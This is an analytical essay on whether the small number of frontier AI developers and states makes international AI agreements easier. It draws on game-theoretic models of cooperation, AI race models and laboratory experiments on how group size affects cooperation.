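# Few frontier-capable states and firms as a condition for international AI agreements

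## The claim that few developers make agreement easier

Training the most capable AI systems takes so much money and specialised hardware that only a small number of companies do it, nearly all of them American or Chinese. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory able to train AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. A frontier-capable state hosts at least one frontier developer and the computing power it needs. Many writers on AI governance argue that if only a few actors hold the technology, an international agreement to limit it or make it safer should be easier to reach, easier to check and harder for outsiders to undo than an agreement on something that thousands of firms make in a hundred countries.

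Charlie Andrade, a political science student at the University of Kansas, gives the plainest version of the argument. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (Andrade, 2026), a runner-up in an essay contest run by the blog China Focus, compares frontier AI with the trade war. For a decade, Washington used tariffs and export controls to pull American firms out of China, but most rerouted their business instead of leaving. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, yet total imports kept rising because companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Andrade says, without citing a source, that 50,000 exporters were behind that trade, whereas perhaps two dozen organisations across both countries hold the chips and models at the frontier. If the two governments wanted outside auditors to examine large training runs, they would have to deal with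 only about twenty laboratories "whose chief executives can be summoned by name".

Andrade expects the advantage to fade. Chinese laboratories already sell access to their models in South-East Asia and the Middle East, and commercial ties like those that defeated the tariffs could form around AI too. On his view, a rule that would bind if negotiated now might not if negotiated in five years.

The contrast supports less than Andrade claims. The essay names nine laboratories, three American and six Chinese, so "two dozen" loosely allows for others. More importantly, the trade war was also a dispute between two governments, and differed in how many firms each government had to steer. The comparison with exporters therefore helps show whether a government can hold its own companies to an agreement, but hardly helps show whether the two governments will reach one. Tariffs were also a means of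 pressure, whereas a safety rule would need both governments' consent. Andrade makes that point as well, arguing that neither government gains from a catastrophic AI failure in the other's country. This shared risk may explain some of what the essay attributes to the small number of developers.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar premise about states in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a treaty to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that campaigns against building such AI. They regard the United States and China as the two most important participants in any AI agreement, because most frontier development happens there and because together they have the influence to bring in nearly everyone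 else. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that if both countries paused with no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Training compute and the two meanings of "frontier"

There are few frontier developers mostly because of the cost. Engineers measure training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ (four trillion trillion) FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Training on that scale requires thousands of specialised chips. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so ten thousand at that price would cost more than $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity. In the United States, private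 investors cover most of this expense. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

Cost becomes less of a barrier to reaching a given level of capability as algorithms improve. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for four years, a developer could match today's best systems with about one eightieth of the computation. The leading companies would have built more capable systems by then, so the frontier could still have few companies even if many more could build what now counts as a frontier system.

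Whether that growth matters depends on what "frontier" means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance, notes that the word sometimes means the most capable models at a given time and sometimes any model that could pose large-scale risks. It predicts that verification would be much easier if only the most capable models are of concern. The claim about few developers is strongest under the first definition, because every year more actors become able to reach any fixed level of dangerous capability.

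Some developers also release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. An agreement among developers can cover what they train and publish next, but it cannot recall the copies already in circulation. Andrade considers open-weight models the most worrying of the trends closing the window for an agreement.

### Kinds of agreement, and verification

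A treaty is binding under international law, while a political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not legally binding. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a political commitment in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI systems, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that Donald Trump and Xi reached another understanding in November 2026, on keeping humans in charge of major military decisions, but that neither side has explained how it will work.

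The legal form of an agreement may matter less between great powers than elsewhere. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's computing, and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That motive applies to a treaty almost as much as to a promise.

Agreements can be bilateral (between two states), minilateral (among the few states that matter most for a problem) or multilateral (open to all or most states). Those who argue that few developers make agreement easier usually favour starting with a bilateral one. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* suggests that the Trump administration's preference for bilateral deals may create unexpected opportunities to cooperate with China.

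Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement, using methods that range from satellite photographs to on-site inspections. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that verification matters so much between the two countries because restraint is rational for either only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

### Four claims in one

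The claim that few developers make agreement easier combines four propositions: there are fewer parties to bargain with, there are fewer sites and actors to watch, fewer outsiders can undo the deal, and host governments can make their companies comply. Some of these could be true even if others are false.

Events in September 2026 showed how quickly a small group can reach a common position, which is hard to imagine 50,000 exporters doing. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories took nine hours on a single Saturday to endorse a slower pace of development. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the end of the month six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

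But developers who share a position may still not agree on terms. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and having few developers reduces none of these. Agreement is even harder between the US and Chinese governments. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Even two parties can deadlock if each wants to be first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees the small number of companies as part of the danger, because a handful of them racing for market share and investors' money without outside restraint is likely to produce the worst outcomes.

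The case for easier monitoring rests on hardware. Frontier training needs large, visible installations and a steady supply of advanced chips, and few companies make what goes into them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The comparison strongly supports the idea that chips can be counted as they leave the factory, but it is less helpful for learning what their owners do with them.

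Some proposals would place outside evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, wants every frontier company to give such evaluators lasting, employee-level access, and calls this the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents coordination among companies in democracies, and then with authoritarian governments, as further steps that may be much harder. It is easy to imagine placing evaluators in ten companies, but doing so in a thousand would require a larger inspectorate than anyone has proposed.

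The difficulty of catching up supports the advocates' case on outsiders. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), judges that no state besides the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of AI production, however much it spends. But an outsider might seriously damage an agreement without that access. Finke considers a country that stays out of an agreement, acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve. Finke thinks that once such a country had a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories, they might have legal grounds to leave, since the law of treaties allows withdrawal after certain fundamental and unforeseen changes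 of circumstance. If so, a single outsider could end the agreement. Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), does not assume that developers will be few either, and describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI.

The remaining proposition is that governments can make their companies comply, which is what Andrade's comparison with exporters really addresses. Andrade describes the laboratories as closely tied to the state and in several cases financially dependent on it. For the American side this looks doubtful. An analysis of technology policy in Lawfare finds that federal purchases make up less than 1 percent of sales at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. A government has other means of control, including law and export rules. Having few companies makes it practical for a government to impose a rule, but doesn't affect whether it wants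 to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms that the White House gave the assembled technology leaders as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement about whether small numbers make agreement easier comes from people counting different things. There are at least four things to count: the states that sign an agreement, the states that have the capability, the firms that have it, and the facilities that someone must check.

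Negotiators choose the number of signatories. There were two in Lima, Finke's scenario has China and the members of NATO sign, and Scher and colleagues want almost every state to join eventually. An agreement with many signatories can restrain very little, because most states have no frontier development to restrain. Chatham House, a London institute, observes that developing countries largely lack this capability and depend on the United States or China for the technology. For the same reason, an agreement between two states may cover nearly all existing capability.

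Counts of the states with frontier capability usually come to two. Firms are harder to count. Estimates range from the 5 to 10 companies that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would focus on to Andrade's two dozen, depending on how close to the frontier a company must be to count. A new laboratory in California would add a firm without changing the number of states, while the first frontier developer in a third country would increase both numbers and add another government, with its own interests, to the negotiations.

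The more cautious an agreement is, the less inspectors benefit from having few developers to monitor, because a stricter limit covers more facilities. If an agreement limited only the very largest training runs, inspectors might need to watch a modest number of giant data centres. Scher and colleagues propose a far lower limit, which would prohibit any concentration of more than sixteen H100-class chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about half a million dollars, which is within the budget of many universities and ordinary companies. A treaty with two leading states and perhaps twenty relevant developers could therefore still have a very large number of places to inspect.

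The claim is stronger if agreements among a few holders of a technology have formed more easily, lasted longer or allowed closer checking than comparable agreements among many, and if the US and Chinese governments can make their own developers comply. It is weaker if talks between two rivals fail about as often as talks among many parties, or if newcomers and published models undermine an agreement among the few before it has done much good.

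## What game theory says about the number of parties

The best-known argument that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson conjectured that only a small group can sustain full cooperation on something that benefits every member, including those who do not contribute. His reasoning was intuitive and rested on reciprocity. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) knew of no formal proof of the conjecture and supplied one for agreements between states.

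The conjecture needed a proof because the standard mathematics does not support it. Game theorists usually represent the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Players who meet only once defect. Results known as folk theorems show that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defectors, provided they care enough about the future. These theorems hold for any number of players, so they give no reason to expect two countries to cooperate more easily than two hundred.

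### Barrett's limit on the size of an agreement

Barrett explains that the folk theorems require only that no single country would gain by departing from the plan, but real governments can also meet and change the plan together. A self-enforcing agreement, one that every party prefers to obey and remain in without outside enforcement, therefore needs a punishment that the other countries would actually carry out.

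The model has N identical countries, of which z cooperate. A country that defects receives bz, and one that cooperates receives −c + dz, where c is the cost of cooperating, and b and d are the benefits each cooperating country brings to a defector and to a cooperator. Barrett assumes that d is at least as large as b, and that c is greater than d, so a country that cooperates alone loses by it.

Suppose the countries agree to cooperate until one defects, and to all defect forever after that. Once they are all defecting, each receives zero. No country would return to cooperation alone, because it would receive −c + d, which is negative. But if all N returned together, each would receive −c + dN, which is positive. They would therefore have good reason to drop the punishment and start again, and a country thinking of cheating would know this.

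Barrett therefore considers a milder punishment. The country that cheated must cooperate for one round while all the others defect, and then everyone cooperates again. During that round there is one cooperator, so each punishing country receives b. If the others forgave the cheat immediately, each would receive −c + dN. They will punish only if b is at least as large as −c + dN, which rearranges to:

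N ≤ (b + c)/d

The limit exists because countries that punish must give up cooperation for a while, and each gives up more when there are more countries. Barrett also proves that no other strategy meeting the same requirements would support a larger group. Three numerical examples show how much the limit can vary.

| b | d | c | (b + c)/d | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
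| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 | 150 |

With the numbers in the first row, three countries would each receive 3 by punishing and 5 by forgiving, so they would forgive. With two countries, the one that punishes receives 3 and would receive only 2 by forgiving, so it would punish. The numbers in the second row meet Barrett's definition of a prisoner's dilemma only when six or seven countries play, so both possible group sizes exceed the ceiling of four.

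A higher cost c raises the limit, because forgiveness is then worth less to the punishers, but it also reduces what everyone gains from cooperating. With the last row's numbers, a group of 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but it is worth only 1 to each of them. Full cooperation among 150 countries would be worth 446 to each with the first row's numbers, but only two countries can sustain it. Barrett concludes that very large groups can cooperate fully only when the gains are small.

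Barrett's real-world example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which nearly every country joined. A ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted, so the treaty added relatively little. It also threatened non-members with trade restrictions, which the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not.

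Barrett also models the separate problem of states that always honour the treaties they sign but may decline to sign. With the first row's numbers and five countries, two sign and three stay out. Each signatory receives 2 and each outsider receives 6. In a prisoner's dilemma, an American-Chinese agreement might therefore hold between its two parties and still give other countries a reason not to join.

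### How well AI restraint fits

Much of this describes AI reasonably well. If slower or safer development lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, every country benefits, including those that did nothing, and no world authority can make the United States or China keep a promise. In Barrett's model, (b + c)/d is always greater than two, so two sufficiently patient countries can always sustain full cooperation, but three may not be able to. This supports the claim that an agreement is easier to keep when there are few frontier-capable states.

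However, the countries in Barrett's model are identical, unlike the United States and China. Whichever is behind may see a freeze as a defeat, which is why Goldstein and Salib doubt that China would accept permanent second place. The countries in the model can also see at once who has defected, whereas a laboratory could conceal a training run. A state that allowed enough inspection to rule this out might expose its military or commercial secrets.

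A possible winner-take-all prize is even harder to fit into the model, because punishment requires a later round. A side that gained a decisive lead by cheating once might leave the other unable to retaliate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a race between two states or blocs and concludes that an agreement is more stable the less it raises the first defector's chance of winning and the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Neither factor depends directly on the number of parties.

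Competition over AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns 5 points to each of two actors if neither races. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, because winning is dangerous even for the winner. Each actor therefore does best by holding back if it is confident that the other will too. That confidence is easier to reach with fewer parties. A state that is 95 percent sure of each partner independently can be only about 63 percent sure that nine partners will all hold back. The points are assumptions, though, and a government that expected to win safely would choose different ones.

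Barrett warns against applying the theory to companies. If the law lets firms cooperate, they can sign contracts that courts enforce, so their agreements don't have to be self-enforcing. If the law forbids cooperation, they may be unable to negotiate openly. The limit on N applies to states, so a country with ten frontier developers counts as one party.

### Relative gains between two rivals

Having fewer states can also make cooperation harder. Governments may care about how much they gain compared with a rival (relative gains), as well as how much they gain themselves. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more.

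In a simplified example, which is not Snidal's own model, two of n states make a deal from which each gains g. Each values the deal at its own gain minus a fraction r of its rivals' average gain. Only one of its n − 1 rivals has gained anything, so this value is g(1 − r/(n − 1)). If r is 0.8, the deal is worth 0.2g to each when there are two states and 0.8g when there are five. If r is 1 and there are only two states, they have no reason to make a deal that benefits them equally.

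The deal is worth more in this example only because the bystanders gain nothing. If all five states gained g, the average rival would gain g as well, and the deal would again be worth only 0.2g to each. An agreement that spared every country an AI catastrophe would be closer to the second case. More AI powers might therefore soften the American-Chinese rivalry less than Snidal's result first suggests.

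Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, criticised two of Snidal's assumptions. Mosher argued that states compare percentage gains, so the same gain means more to a small state than to a large one, and that the number of states usually rises because one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. Under these assumptions, concern for relative gains can still obstruct cooperation as the number of states grows. The argument about percentage gains seems relevant to AI, where a lagging state may gain proportionally more from the same advance. Break-up is less relevant, because a new frontier-capable state would most likely be an existing country that had caught up.

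Snidal found that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. So having only two main rivals is a serious obstacle to agreement if winning the AI race looks safe and decisive, but less of one if *Against racing to AGI* is right that the payoffs are not those of a prisoner's dilemma.

### Holding out for better terms

States must choose an agreement before they can keep it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models both problems together. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Each prefers a different deal, but both prefer either deal to none. Each holds out, though delay hurts both, until one gives in. They then enter a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each could gain by cheating until the other noticed.

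If the states care a lot about the future, enforcement is easier, because future punishment weighs more heavily against a quick gain from cheating. Faster detection helps for the same reason. But caring about the future also makes both states bargain harder, because they put more value on the years of benefit from the better deal and are more willing to wait for it. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, measured against having no deal, and the states discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the average delay is one year. If they discounted by 2 percent, the same formula would give five years.

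Fearon applies this to the nuclear arms race of the 1950s, which had only two main parties. American officials doubted that they could verify an agreement, but Fearon thinks the terms were the greater obstacle. In 1955 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not sustain the competition indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. A government that believes its chips or economy will let it outlast its rival could reason the same way about AI.

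Having more parties can help reduce delay. A state that holds out in a group negotiation risks seeing the others make a deal without it, and Fearon expects this risk to discourage holding out, at least by states the agreement could do without. During talks on the Single European Act, France and Germany repeatedly threatened to set up their own free trade area when Britain stalled. Neither the United States nor China can make that threat to the other over frontier AI, because a deal without either would leave out much of what it was meant to control.

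Time pressure could favour agreement. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of a deal will last only a limited time. If Andrade is right that the opportunity to control frontier AI will close within a few years, the two governments have less to gain from waiting for better terms. But they have more reason to hold out if they believe an early agreement will fix the balance of power for decades.

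Fearon is also more optimistic than Snidal about relative gains between two states. He argues that concern about relative gains blocks a deal only if the states can neither promise not to exploit a future advantage nor divide the benefits in a way that preserves the present balance. In principle, two governments could adjust the terms until neither gained on the other. Fearon allows that cautious states might still refuse if they were unsure how the gains would turn out, and with AI they would be very unsure.

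### What changes when a third state joins

Zagare (2021) examined an arms race among three states in *Multilateral Arms Races*. If all three hold back, each receives 1, and if all three arm, each receives 0. A state that arms alone receives 4/3 and leaves the other two with 1/3 each. Those two do best as a pair by holding back, but either could raise its own payoff to 2/3 by arming as well. The pair therefore faces its own dilemma within the three-state one. Zagare notes that experiments with human players have also found less cooperation among three than between two.

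Restraint by only some states can still benefit them if enough take part. In Zagare's example, each state that holds back creates benefits for the whole system worth twice what it gives up. A coalition therefore gains from restraint if it includes more than half of the states, meaning at least two out of three or six out of ten. It can then try to compensate the rest for joining. In the three-state case, the two that hold back could raise the third's payoff to 5/3, above the 4/3 it receives by arming alone, and still keep 2/3 each, twice what they had before it joined.

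The naval conferences between the world wars followed this pattern. The United States and Britain, the two leading powers, had to agree with each other before they could make Japan an offer. In 1921 they agreed on a proposal to limit American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan wanted 10:10:7 but accepted the proposal after the other two let it keep a newer battleship and promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific. When the three met again in 1927 to limit smaller warships, the Americans and British could not agree on what parity between them meant, and the talks failed.

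Large forums may also depend on small groups. The international institutions set up after 1945 had fairly low barriers to entry, as Kahler (1992) observed of the trade system, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) summarise Kahler's view as that multilateralism generally works only in small groups of intensive cooperators. If so, the number of states taking part in a forum is a poor guide to how many are cooperating intensively.

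### Deep and narrow, or shallow and broad

Negotiators can often get more signatures by asking for less. The economist Bård Harstad analyses this trade-off for climate treaties in *On International Cooperation* (2024). In a standard model he describes, at most three countries join an agreement that takes full account of its members' interests. Each member has to do more for the others. It can escape this burden by leaving, but the remaining members then stop taking its interests into account.

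In Harstad's model, each member of an agreement gives weight w to the other members' welfare when it decides how much to contribute. A fully ambitious agreement has w = 1. Countries are willing to stay in a group of m members only if m ≤ 1 + 2/w. That allows up to three members when w is 1, five when w is 0.5 and 21 when w is 0.1. A shallow agreement, with a low w, need not achieve less overall, because the extra members make up for the weaker commitments. Harstad uses this to explain the move from the Kyoto Protocol, under which 37 countries had binding targets, to the Paris Agreement, in which 195 signatories set their own.

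A shallow agreement is worthwhile only if there are many important countries to attract. Two frontier-capable states are within the three-party limit for a fully ambitious agreement, and weakening it would attract no other important state. Under Harstad's model, a deep bilateral deal on AI is therefore the better choice for now. If five or ten states could build frontier systems, negotiators would face the same pressure to ask for less that climate negotiators have faced.

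The limit of three also depends on how far ahead countries look. Suppose countries can leave but not return, and each considers what the others would do after it left. A group of four is unstable, because one member can leave and the other three will stay. A group of five can hold, because if one member left, another would follow, leaving only three. The next stable groups have eight, 13 and 20 members. Harstad also shows that, for a fixed level of contribution, members of a larger group each have more to lose by cheating, so an agreement can become easier to keep as it grows. Barrett's result is the opposite, partly because countries in Harstad's model cannot renegotiate the punishment.

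The distribution of power among the parties matters as well as their number. Stone and colleagues model a leading state that chooses how much to ask of others, knowing that some will refuse if it asks too much. In their model, a very dominant leader forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a less dominant one forms a broader coalition that contributes less. However, the model has only one leader, and two states could each try to lead on AI.

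### Models of AI races

The models so far treat AI as one case of a general problem. Others deal specifically with the race to build AI and how the number of competitors affects safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams, each with a random capability between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

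If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own victory riskier. When μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. These risks rise to about 67 and 83 percent, respectively, if all the teams know one another's capabilities.

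Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, so that capability matters far more than risk-taking, the formula gives a 3 percent risk with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. When μ is 1, five teams are again more dangerous than two.

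Armstrong and colleagues mostly support the view that fewer competitors are safer, but their model doesn't include an agreement between the teams. Having more competitors might make an agreement more valuable without making it easier to reach. The competitors in their model are also development teams, not governments.

More recent models differ on how much the number of parties matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a 2026 result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that its main result, about racing under a shared risk of disaster, holds for any number of players. If the incentive to race is the same with two players as with ten, reducing the number from ten to two would not remove it.

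*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the further the leading firm gets ahead of that research, the greater the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In one pattern the paper studies, the firm behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Under some conditions, however, the only possible outcome is that both firms race for ever. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes results from a similar two-firm model, in which low risk sustains perpetual racing, high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make slowing down harder to sustain.

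That last result seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safest when they know least about one another. In their model the teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just gives the leader a reason to take more risks. Firms that choose repeatedly can use the same knowledge to respond to what a rival does. The repeated case is more relevant to designing an agreement, and in that case even two firms may struggle if they cannot see each other's progress.

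Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a simple race in groups of two to five. Each player chose between a slow, safe step and a faster, unsafe one, and a winner that had taken many unsafe steps was more likely to lose everything. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. This is weak evidence about governments or companies. In a test of its grasp of the game, one small model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of play only 22 percent of the time.

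## Laboratory experiments on group size and cooperation

According to the standard theory of repeated games, nine players can sustain cooperation as easily as two if the payoffs stay the same. *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) tested whether people behave that way. At a laboratory in Düsseldorf, 142 participants each played 21 short games in groups of two, three, four, six or nine, with new partners each time. In the basic version, the payoffs were the same for every group size. Each player earned 14 points if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. In mixed cases, a player's earnings depended on the share of the others who cooperated. In a group of nine, for example, if four of the other eight cooperated, a player earned 14 by defecting and 10 by cooperating.

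In half of the sessions, players could only cooperate or defect, but they could switch at any moment. They always saw how many others were cooperating, though in groups of three or more they could not see who had defected. Each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average, so players could not wait until the final second to defect.

Cooperation fell steadily as groups grew, from an average of 57.2 percent in pairs to 13.2 percent in groups of nine. Full cooperation was common in groups of two and three but rare or absent in groups of four or more, which lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute. With practice, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven, but larger groups did not improve.

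### Why larger groups failed

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about which strategy the other players will choose. They compare a player who always defects with one who cooperates until anyone defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The cooperative strategy pays off in the long run only if every other player starts out cooperating too. If a player in a group of N thinks that each of the others will do so with probability p, cooperating is the better choice in the basic version only if:

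p ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ)^(1/(N − 1))

Here δ is the weight a player puts on the next moment of play compared with the present one. It was about 0.998 in the experiment, because a game was very unlikely to end in any given tenth of a second. The formula gives a minimum p of 0.2 percent in a pair, 12 percent in a group of four and 45 percent in a group of nine.

This explains the direction of the result better than its magnitude. A player who thought each of the others equally likely to cooperate or defect should have cooperated even in a group of nine. Players in the large groups must have been more pessimistic than that or reasoned in some other way.

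When a lone defector earned 22 points instead of 18, cooperation fell by about 12 percentage points on average, and the effect of group size was not statistically significant. A decisive lead in AI would be a large payoff for a lone defector, so having few frontier-capable states may help less if governments believe such a lead is possible.

In the other sessions, players could also choose any level of cooperation between none and full. They cooperated much less, and only a few pairs reached almost full cooperation, even though the extra choices could have let them build trust gradually. This is a reason to be cautious about AI agreements in which each side tightens its limits a little at a time and waits for the other to follow. A rule that a party clearly either obeys or breaks may be easier to keep.

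Talking can reduce strategic uncertainty. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite a similar experiment by Boczoń and colleagues, with groups of two, four and ten, in which communication improved coordination. Governments negotiate before they commit themselves, so the Düsseldorf results probably exaggerate how badly a larger group of states would do.

### When larger groups cooperate more

Adding people to a group can also change how much each person gains when someone else cooperates. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2014) recruited Americans online to play one of two games once. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could give up 10 cents to give the others 30 cents in total. A single partner received all 30 cents, while in a group of eleven the other ten players received 3 cents each. About 41 percent of the 75 people playing in pairs cooperated,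 compared with 26 percent of the 78 playing in groups of eleven.

The other game was a public goods game, in which each player had 10 cents and chose how much to pay into a common pool. Every cent in the pool paid half a cent to every member of the group. If everyone gave everything, each member would end up with 20 cents in a group of four and two dollars in a group of forty. Giving a cent cost the giver half a cent in both cases, but it paid out ten times as much in total in the larger group. The average contribution was 3.9 cents in groups of four and 6.9 cents in groups of forty. Barcelo and Capraro conclude that size by itself reduces cooperation, and that larger groups cooperate more only when size makes cooperating more valuable or less costly.

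Most of the other evidence fits this explanation. In *Group Size and Cooperation*, Hamburger, Guyer and Fox (1975) offered players the same expected payoffs in groups of three and seven, and the groups of three cooperated markedly more. Zelmer's review of 27 public goods experiments, cited by Barcelo and Capraro, found that group size had a moderate positive effect on cooperation.

The benefits of cooperation may also rise quickly at first and then level off. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) tested this case and found that middle-sized groups cooperated more than small or large ones. Researchers had seen the same pattern among households monitoring the Wolong Nature Reserve in China, where each household made the most effort in middle-sized groups.

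An agreement not to train dangerous AI systems looks more like the prisoner's dilemma than the public goods game. If a third state became frontier-capable, one more government would have to hold back, but the first two would gain no more from restraint. Sharing safety research is closer to the public goods game, because every developer can use the same finding. Limits on development may therefore work best among a few states, while research cooperation could benefit from more members.

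### The number of firms that can collude

Economists have long studied a related problem among companies. Firms in the same market all earn more if each produces less and keeps prices high, but each is tempted to sell more while the others hold back. Tacit collusion is when firms restrain themselves without an explicit agreement. It harms customers, but studying it can show whether competitors can limit themselves when no authority enforces the limit.

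Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones in which groups of two to five players acted as firms choosing how much to produce. Pairs sometimes colluded. Groups of three tended to produce at the Nash level, the output at which no firm could gain by changing its own production alone. Groups of four or five never colluded and usually produced at least that much.

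Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2016), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran experimental markets for 1,200 periods because earlier research had found that competitive firms slowly learned to collude over that time. Firms in their two-firm markets also learned to collude, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

Experimental results differ on the group size at which cooperation breaks down. The groups of three in Düsseldorf learned to cooperate, while three firms in the market experiments generally did not. Barcelo and Capraro also describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma by Grujić and colleagues in which pairs cooperated more than groups of three, which cooperated about as much as groups of four or five. The difference matters for AI because a third frontier-capable state could either be a manageable complication or make restraint much harder. The exact threshold matters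 less for companies, because even low estimates put the number of frontier developers at five or more. If they behave like the firms in these experiments, that is already too many for tacit restraint, and they would probably need an explicit agreement or a government rule.

Most participants in such experiments are students, and experienced decision-makers may behave differently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes a 2014 study by Waichman and colleagues in which players who could not communicate colluded more often in markets with two firms than in markets with three. However, the difference was not statistically significant among the managers who took part.

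### From players to governments

These experiments are the best evidence that the number of parties itself matters, because the experimenters could change it while keeping the payoffs the same. No historical comparison is that clean. But the experiments left out much of what makes international agreements difficult. Like the countries in Barrett's model, the players in Düsseldorf had identical payoffs and saw every defection immediately. Each player also decided alone, with no companies to control and no election that might bring in a successor who rejected the deal. The stakes were also small, with participants earning between 10 and 18 euros.

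Some of these differences could increase the advantage of small numbers. When there are only two states, each has only one other to watch and knows who is responsible for any defection it detects. Unequal power could reduce the advantage, because a state negotiating with a single stronger rival has no third party to turn to. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

### Exercises in which people play governments and AI companies

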